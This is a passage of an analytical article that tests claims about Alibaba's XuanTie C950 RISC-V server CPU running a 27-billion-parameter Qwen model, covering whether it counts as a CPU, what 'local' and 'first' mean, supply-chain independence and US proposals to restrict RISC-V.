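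SpacemiT did so on the K3. The chip's eight AI cores are RISC-V cores, but its operating system keeps ordinary programs off them. Carmo had an AI coding tool take apart SpacemiT's software and found that a program must write an identification number to a special system file before it can ask to run on the AI cores.

The C950's matrix unit is a separate design, so a customer could presumably build a chip without it. That chip would lack much of the hardware behind the August figures. Matrix hardware is also optional in other CPU families. Intel has largely kept AMX to its server chips, and many Arm processors lack SME.

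The C950's matrix unit counts as part of the CPU by the first two tests and probably by the third. The fourth test doesn't count against it, because the result is the same for AMX and SME. 钟's phrase "pure CPU" is therefore fair by the standard people already apply to Intel.

*Toward Open ISA Supercomputing* applies that standard in its llama.cpp tests. It treats Intel's Sapphire Rapids, Nvidia's Grace and Sophgo's SG2044 all as CPUs, although only Sapphire Rapids has a matrix unit, called AMX. A Sapphire Rapids core processed prompts about five times as fast as it generated text, probably with help from AMX. The ratio was less than two for Grace and the SG2044.

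Running Qwen3.8-27B "without a GPU" is also less unusual than it sounds. The vLLM documentation includes instructions for running it on Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which are not GPUs either. Peddie makes the more informative claim that the C950 handles AI work without a separate NPU.

### The RK1828 and the D20

ITBear reported that the RK1828 and Jiangyuan's D20 contain XuanTie processors and already run Qwen3.8-27B efficiently. This could suggest that several RISC-V processors had done the same thing as the C950.

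In the RK1828, however, the NPU does the model's arithmetic. Forlinx describes the RK1828 as an accelerator for a host chip such as Rockchip's RK3588, which has Arm cores. The host schedules the work. It also converts tokens to numbers, because the table for that step would take up too much of the accelerator's memory. Rockchip's slides, *RK182X 让设备真正“听懂、看懂、思考”*, describe the same division, in which the host runs the operating system and network connections and the accelerator runs the model. Neither document mentions the XuanTie cores, which presumably manage the NPU.

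One RK1828 is also too small for Qwen3.8-27B. Rockchip lists support for models of up to 8 billion parameters on the 5 GB version. Even if the host keeps the token table, a 4-bit copy of the rest takes about 13.6 GB, which would fit on three chips with very little memory to spare, or on four with more room. ITBear's claim can therefore be true only if several chips worked together or the host did much of the calculation.

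Less is known about the D20. GMT8 Press' *The first domestic computational power center-grade inference acceleration card is officially released* (2025) describes it as an accelerator card with two AI chips that Jiangyuan developed itself. The article doesn't mention XuanTie or identify the circuits that do the arithmetic. The XuanTie cores may just manage separate AI circuits, a common arrangement in accelerators, or they could drive the AI circuits with their own instructions, as in the C950.

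In either case, the D20 is an add-on card for another computer, so it doesn't show that a RISC-V CPU can run the model on its own.

### "Locally"

A model runs locally if it runs on hardware that the user controls. In AMD's guide to Qwen3.8-27B, for example, a developer runs the model on the same PC they use to write and test their programs, and the prompts never leave it.

A 64-core server in a company's own building is a less clear case of running a model locally. The company controls the server, but its employees still send prompts over a network to a machine in another room.

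| Where the model runs | Who controls the hardware | Do prompts leave the organisation? | Does it work without a network? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's laptop | The user | No | Yes |
| A C950 server in the company's own room | The company | No | No, except at the server itself |
| A C950 server in Alibaba's cloud | Alibaba | Yes | No |

The second arrangement is local to the company but not to the employee's device. That may be enough for a hospital that needs to keep patient records in the building, but it would not help an engineer who wants to use the model at a remote site with no signal.

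Rockchip's slides give four reasons to run a model on the device itself: privacy, quick responses, lower cloud fees, and reliability when the connection is poor. A company's own server can provide the first three, but its reliability still depends on the network between it and the user.

The second and third rows of the table could involve the same server, with only its location and owner changed. Whether a processor is "local" therefore depends on where it is and who owns it.

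The word "locally" could also mislead readers about the C950's size. Many phones have 8 to 16 GB of memory, too little for a typical 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B along with everything else on the phone. A laptop with 32 GB could hold that copy. A customer could put a few C950 cores in a laptop chip, but the announced 30 tokens per second is for 64 cores and probably a server's memory system.

钟 suggested that this kind of processor could in future be useful for "private deployment", meaning on an organisation's own machines. In August, customers couldn't yet buy a C950 server, so any C950 machine was presumably local only to Alibaba or its partners.

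### "First"

The August articles disagree about what the C950 was first to do. 钟's headline limits the claim to RISC-V server CPUs, while his article applies it to all RISC-V processors. Carter goes further and writes that no RISC-V chip had ever done this.

People were running language models on RISC-V servers at least two years earlier. PerfXLM, a program its developers presented at a RISC-V conference in 2024, had run Llama 7B (7 billion parameters) on the SG2042, and Poveda Rodrigo and colleagues compare their own results with it. *Research on LLM Acceleration Using the High-Performance RISC-V Processor "Xiangshan" (Nanhu Version)* (2024) describes another early effort, which used matrix instructions for an open-source RISC-V core.

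The V-Seek team then ran models with 8 and 14 billion parameters at 4-bit precision. As part of this work, they stopped the operating system from moving data between regions of the SG2042's memory. Such moves can help programs with changing needs, but a language model reads the same parameters in the same order for every token. With the moves switched off and the data spread evenly across the regions, the 8-billion-parameter model generated 4.32 tokens per second and the 14-billion-parameter model generated 2.29.

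Their machine had 128 GB of memory, easily enough for a 4-bit copy of a 27-billion-parameter model. At the same efficiency, it would have generated a little over one token per second. RISC-V machines could therefore run a model of this size by 2025, and the C950's advance is to run it faster.

#### Larger models before August

By June 2026, Carmo had run a pruned version of an earlier Qwen model, with 28 billion parameters, on the K3. It generated 6.5 tokens per second on a programming task. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so it is much easier to run than Qwen3.8-27B. The largest dense model in his tests had 12 billion parameters. The 28-billion-parameter result still contradicts any claim that depends only on a model's total size.

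Alibaba's own March statement is a bigger problem for the August claim. In it, Alibaba said that XuanTie hardware ran Qwen3-235B-A22B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, more than Qwen3.8-27B has in total. If the March statement is accurate, the C950 had already run a model that was more demanding in both total parameters and parameters used per token.

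The March report gave no speeds and did not identify the machine, so it may have described a simulation or a very slow prototype. But the August reports did not identify the machine either, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss only the March result for that reason.

Li's article on the March launch also claimed that the C950 was the first CPU to natively support models with hundreds of billions of parameters. This was wrong if "natively" has its usual meaning. In January 2025, the engineer Matthew Carrigan published instructions for a $6,000 computer that ran DeepSeek R1, which is the same size as V3, on two AMD server processors without a GPU.

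#### Other RISC-V AI hardware

The claim is weaker still if accelerators count. GMT8 Press reported in November 2025 that a testing laboratory had confirmed the D20 could run Qwen3-235B. If ITBear is right that the D20 contains XuanTie cores, a product with RISC-V cores was running a much larger model nine months before the C950 announcement. *刚刚，业界首个RISC-V AI算力超节点方案，首秀WAIC 2026* (云鹏, July 2026) reported on a RISC-V AI "supernode", a group of linked AI chips, which the headline calls the industry's first.

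Lingyu, a server processor from the Chinese company RiVAI, is a possible rival to the C950. TMTPost's *RIVAI Launches China's First Fully Self-Developed High-Performance RISC-V Server Chip* reports that RiVAI designed it to support large models like DeepSeek. According to TechPowerUp, it combines 32 general-purpose cores with eight cores for AI. Neither report describes a test with a particular model, so they don't disprove the August claim.

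#### What remains of the claim

| Version of the claim | Earlier case | Is it true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First language model on a RISC-V server CPU | Llama 7B on the SG2042, by 2024 | No |
| First model with at least 27 billion parameters on RISC-V cores | A 28-billion-parameter model on the K3, June 2026 | No |
| First model that uses at least 27 billion parameters per token | DeepSeek V3 on XuanTie hardware, March 2026 | No, if Alibaba's March statement is accurate |
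| First dense model of about 27 billion parameters on a RISC-V CPU | Possibly Qwen3.6-27B on the C950 | Uncertain |
| First published speed of about 30 tokens per second for such a model on a RISC-V CPU | None known | Probably |

The fourth version is uncertain. According to ITBear, XuanTie and Qwen had adapted a series of models to RISC-V, from Qwen3.6-Plus to Qwen3.8-27B. That series may include Qwen3.6-27B, the new model's dense predecessor, which the XuanTie team could easily have run on the C950 first without announcing it.

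The claim to be first is defensible in a narrow sense, that the C950 is the first RISC-V CPU with a published speed of about 30 tokens per second for a dense 27-billion-parameter model, without a separate accelerator. Calling it the first to *reach* that speed would require Alibaba to confirm that the team measured it on a real 64-core machine.

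## Whether RISC-V makes Alibaba less dependent on foreign suppliers

RISC-V lets Alibaba design processors without a licence from a foreign company. It doesn't help Alibaba get those processors manufactured, which is now the harder problem. To replace Nvidia's GPUs, Alibaba relies mainly on its Zhenwu accelerators, a separate product line from the C950.

Most of the case for the C950 as a step towards independence appears in 钟's article of 20 August. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

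1. RISC-V needs no licence from Arm, Intel or AMD.
2. Alibaba designs the processor core, the software library and the model.
3. A CPU can run useful models without Nvidia GPUs.
4. Alibaba can therefore run AI on technology it controls.

The premises are largely true, but they leave out the factories and tools needed to turn a design into a chip.

### What a licence-free instruction set saves

A company that designs a CPU normally licenses the instruction set from its owner. For example, AMD has a licence from Intel and Apple has one from Arm, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

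钟 presents the absence of a licence fee as a cost saving, but the stronger argument for RISC-V is that it requires no licence that a government could block. In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba could not buy Arm's most powerful server cores because Arm expected the US and British governments to refuse export licences. In a letter to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US senator Mark Warner (2025) complained that Chinese companies could sell RISC-V chips without a licence that the agency could withhold.

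Using RISC-V also avoids Arm's royalties, but these are small compared with the cost of designing a chip. Suppose a company spends $300 million designing a server chip and sells 300,000 of them at $3,000 each. The design costs $1,000 per chip, while a 5 per cent royalty to Arm would cost $150. Alibaba also has to pay its own engineers to design the C950 core, work that Arm would otherwise have done.

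Chip designers also need specialised software to lay out and check billions of transistors. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence dominate this market, along with Germany's Siemens, whose chip software business is based in the United States. In May 2025 the US government restricted their sales to China, then lifted the restrictions about six weeks later. A longer ban would have affected a RISC-V design as much as an Arm one. Under the foundry rules, TSMC now needs a US licence to make almost any 5nm chip that Alibaba designs, whether it uses RISC-V or Arm.

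### One company's core, library and model

钟 argues that Alibaba can redesign parts of its models to suit its processors, and improve the processors by studying real workloads. For instance, if the Gated DeltaNet layers ran slowly on the C950, XuanTie could add an instruction for them, or the Qwen team could choose table sizes that fit the matrix registers better. An outside chip designer would have to wait for a model to be released before adapting a chip to it.

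Alibaba's customers can also tailor the processors. TrendForce reports that DAMO Academy told CNBC this flexibility makes XuanTie CPUs perform more than 30 per cent better than "some mainstream products". That figure is hard to interpret without the names of the products or the workload.

The drawback of tailoring is fragmentation, which DAMO Academy's Meng Jianyi described in October as temporary. According to 网易, he explained that every company wants the combination of optional features that best suits its own product.

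*一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根* (半导体产业纵横, 2026) attributes RISC-V's many prototypes and few commercial servers to private extensions, which made customers fear that they could not move their software later. A company that writes code for XuanTie's private matrix instructions has this problem, because it depends on Alibaba much as users of Nvidia's CUDA software depend on Nvidia. Alibaba keeps control, but it may sell fewer designs and get less help from outside programmers.

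#### What the server standards fix

Two standards address part of the problem. One is the RVA23 profile for processor cores. Ubuntu 26.04, the April 2026 release of a widely used version of Linux, fully supports it.

The RISC-V Server Platform Specification 1.0 covers the rest of the machine, including how a server starts up, how expansion cards reach its memory and how administrators monitor it remotely. 网易 reports that the specification was ratified on 6 May 2026. 半导体产业纵横 reports that it was released at a European RISC-V conference in June, which was probably the public launch.

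Before this standard, an operating system supplier might have needed a separate version for each maker's server. Now one version should start on any compliant machine, so a company could switch to another maker's RISC-V server and keep its database running.

The C950 supports RVA23 but also has XuanTie's own matrix instructions, so 半导体产业纵横 overstates the standard's effect when it says RVA23 ended the practice of adding private instructions. The standards make RISC-V servers more interchangeable for ordinary software, but not for fast matrix code.

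### The C950 and the Zhenwu M890

Qwen3.8-27B is good enough at programming to be useful to many companies, and a C950 server could run it while doing ordinary work. The server would also avoid a supply problem with AI accelerators, most of which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States has restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024. The C950 can use ordinary server memory, which the Chinese company CXMT makes. Avoiding the need for HBM may be the best reason to run models on CPUs in China, although 钟 doesn't mention it.

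But Alibaba also has to train models and serve much larger ones to millions of users. For that it has T-Head's Zhenwu M890 accelerators, which it links in "supernodes" of 64. The table's M890 figures come from Peddie's *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative* and 凤凰网科技's *阿里云灵骏真武M890超节点成功适配Qwen3.8，上线百炼提供推理服务* (2026). The C950's arithmetic speed is an estimate.

| | 64-core C950 chip | One M890 | Supernode of 64 M890s |
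| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | 16 to 512 | 600 | 38,400 |
| Memory | Ordinary server memory, amount chosen by the customer | 144 GB of HBM | 9 TB of HBM |
| Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters | 7.2 tokens per second, according to the XuanTie team | Too large to fit | In service in Alibaba's cloud |
| Availability | First servers expected in 2027 | In commercial use | In commercial use |

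The supernode can hold even a 16-bit copy of the 2.4-trillion-parameter model, which takes up 4.9 terabytes, with about 4 terabytes left for users' conversations. Its chips are connected at 800 GB/s, which is faster than the main memory of most servers. 凤凰网科技 reported that optimisation improved the supernode's performance on agent tasks by up to 1.5 times, but gave no speed in tokens per second to compare directly with the C950's 7.2.

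#### Training

Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for every token of training text. For a model with 95 billion active parameters and an assumed 30 trillion tokens of text, that is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. To finish in 100 days with the chips busy a third of the time, Alibaba would need about 9,900 M890s, or between about 12,000 and 370,000 C950s, depending on the estimate of the C950's speed. The chips would also need very fast connections to each other, which the M890 already has but a C950 customer would have to add.

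In November Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company was training its next Qwen model on T-Head's chips. TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) adds that Alibaba's platform for outside developers was running models on Chinese-made chips. Chinese AI companies had usually trained on foreign chips and used domestic ones only to run finished models (王汉星, *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*, 2026). Training on T-Head's chips is therefore a bigger step away from Nvidia than anything in the C950 announcement, though Wu did not say how much of the training ran on them.

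Wu's prepared remarks in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型* (2026) cover T-Head's plans up to 2028 and don't mention XuanTie or RISC-V. The next accelerator, the V900, is three times as fast as the M890 and should enter mass production in the first quarter of 2027. In May, T-Head had scheduled its release for the third quarter of that year, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*.

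T-Head has also been more open with its software than XuanTie. Wang (2026), in *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service*, reported in July that T-Head had open-sourced the software for the Zhenwu chips. XuanTie does not appear to have open-sourced the C950's matrix code.

### How much of the technology Alibaba controls

| What a C950 server needs | Who supplies it | What RISC-V changes |
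| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction set | An open standard, plus XuanTie's additions | Alibaba needs no foreign licence |
| Core design | Alibaba | Alibaba can design and sell it without Arm's or Intel's permission |
| Chip design software | Mostly US-based businesses | Nothing |
| Manufacturing | TSMC, or China's SMIC using many foreign machines | Nothing |
| Memory | South Korean, American and Chinese companies | Nothing |
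| Model | Alibaba | Nothing |

Losing any one of these would stop production, so removing the risk from the first two rows helps only if the supplies in the other rows remain available. US lawmakers have concentrated on manufacturing. In April, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described a bill that would sanction SMIC and other large Chinese chipmakers. It would also give allies such as Japan and the Netherlands 150 days to show progress on tightening their own controls on chipmaking equipment before the US government stepped in.

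Alibaba already seems short of computing power. In September it was aiming for more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, according to TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip as it targets 20GW* (2026). 王汉星 reported that two months later Wu said this target might come down, and cut the forecast for cloud growth in the next financial year from 50 per cent to between 30 and 45 per cent. 王汉星 blames a chip shortage across the Chinese AI industry.

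Wu was more optimistic about domestic supply. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) quotes him as saying it was "developing faster than we expected".

The C950 could add to that supply only if somebody can make it in quantity. According to TrendForce, analysts interviewed by CNBC in March thought the chip's main value was a more resilient supply chain, but expected limited manufacturing capacity to hold back production.

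RISC-V would matter more if SMIC could make enough advanced server chips. Withholding a foreign licence might then be one of the last ways another government could stop Alibaba from building a server processor, but the C950 doesn't need such a licence.

### The case for CPUs in agent systems

Another argument for the C950 is that AI agents need CPUs even when the model runs on a GPU. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using other software. Suppose a shop asks an agent to fix a fault in its website. The model, running on a GPU, chooses a file to read, and a CPU opens it. The model then writes a correction, and the CPU spends two minutes running the website's tests. A company with thousands of agents needs a lot of CPUs for this work.

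网易 reports a forecast that AI servers will move from one CPU for every four or eight GPUs to one for every GPU. Some Nvidia systems already have one CPU for every two GPUs. The article attributes the forecast to "several research institutions and major CPU makers" without naming them, and CPU makers have a commercial interest in it. The ratio is also a crude measure, because a 256-core processor counts the same as a 64-core one.

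Alibaba's spending gives the general idea some support. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports capital spending of 67.7 billion yuan (about $10 billion), 75 per cent more than a year earlier. It lists extra CPU capacity for AI agents, the timing of purchases and higher component prices among the reasons for the increase, but doesn't give the share due to each.

Meng said that agents need fast, low-latency CPUs at a reasonable cost, and that this gives RISC-V a big opportunity. The C950's ordinary cores would do most of the work of running agents, so its SPECint scores are a better guide to its performance on that work than the 30 tokens per second.

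If Alibaba needs several times as many CPUs, designing its own would mean it doesn't have to buy them all from Intel and AMD. But it doesn't need RISC-V to do that, since its chip unit, T-Head, has already designed an Arm processor, the Yitian 710. Using RISC-V can also lead a customer to rely more on Nvidia. In January 2026, SiFive announced that its RISC-V processors would be able to connect directly to Nvidia's GPUs.

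### Where companies use XuanTie processors

Nearly all of the six billion chips with XuanTie cores that Meng announced in October are in embedded products, where a small processor does a fixed job inside a device. 网易 lists microcontrollers, wireless chips, display controllers, audio and video chips, and security chips. This shows that customers trust XuanTie's small cores, but these chips don't need to run a database or a language model. Even in the embedded market, XuanTie's total so far is smaller than the 6.9 billion RISC-V chips that, by one industry estimate, shipped worldwide in 2025 alone.

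Some coverage of the C950, including TrendForce's, cites a figure of 470,000. This is the number of AI accelerators T-Head had shipped by February 2026, not XuanTie's shipments, as the earnings call transcript from Futu makes clear. More than 60 per cent of them served customers outside Alibaba. Shipments of the Zhenwu series had reached 560,000 by May, according to Yicai Global.

Estimates of RISC-V's market share conflict too much to be of much use. 网易 cites a research firm's forecast that RISC-V will reach 25 per cent of global chip shipments in 2030. *国产RISC-V有了新叙事* (Leo张ToB杂谈, 2026) quotes the Chinese computer scientist Ni Guangnan as saying that it had already reached 25 per cent in 2025. The two figures may cover different kinds of chip.

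In the same article, the investor Xu Yinchuan makes a more useful argument. He thinks running AI models could be RISC-V's way into cloud data centres because the work is fairly standardised. A language model repeats a small set of calculations, whereas a bank's server may depend on hundreds of old programs. Xu's firm invests in RISC-V companies, but his reasoning is sound, and the C950 announcement is consistent with it. He also says how quickly this happens will depend on software and customers' tests.

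### US proposals to restrict RISC-V

US lawmakers from both parties first pressed for limits on RISC-V in 2023. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, wanted to require Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese companies on RISC-V, according to Evertiq. A SiFive executive told Reuters that this would be "like banning us from working on the internet". The export control lawyer Kevin Wolf, also quoted in Reuters' *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground*, thought such a rule would be unusual but possible.

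CSET considered the idea legally weak and possibly harmful to the United States. RISC-V International moved to Switzerland in 2020, so US regulators can't stop it from publishing or admitting Chinese members. They could restrict American participants, but the work would probably continue without them, and Chinese companies would gain influence over it. In 2019, controls on Huawei similarly drove American companies out of telecoms standards groups, and BIS had to create an exemption.

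CSET also pointed out that the existing controls targeted AI chips, which usually have their own instruction sets, so RISC-V did little to undermine them. It expected that to change once ordinary CPUs became powerful enough to need a licence. The C950 may be an early example of such a CPU, depending on how many matrix units a chip has.

Warner revived the issue in a letter in September 2025. He wrote that nearly half the seats on RISC-V International's board were held by Chinese companies, including Huawei and Phytium, which are both subject to US trade restrictions. He asked BIS to consider using its "deemed export" powers, under which sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export, and asked for guidance for American companies that take part in such organisations.

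This appears to be the latest US proposal aimed specifically at RISC-V, and there is no sign that BIS has adopted it. Congress has since concentrated on chip sales. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three export control bills to the annual defence bill. The main one would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell AI chips to China for at least 18 months. That would give Alibaba another reason to use its own accelerators, but would not affect its right to use RISC-V.

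Even a strict rule on RISC-V would probably not stop the C950. Alibaba already has the published standard and its own core design, and could keep using both. It would lose some of the American work on later versions of the standard, including the official matrix extension, and perhaps some help with compilers and other shared software that every RISC-V processor needs.
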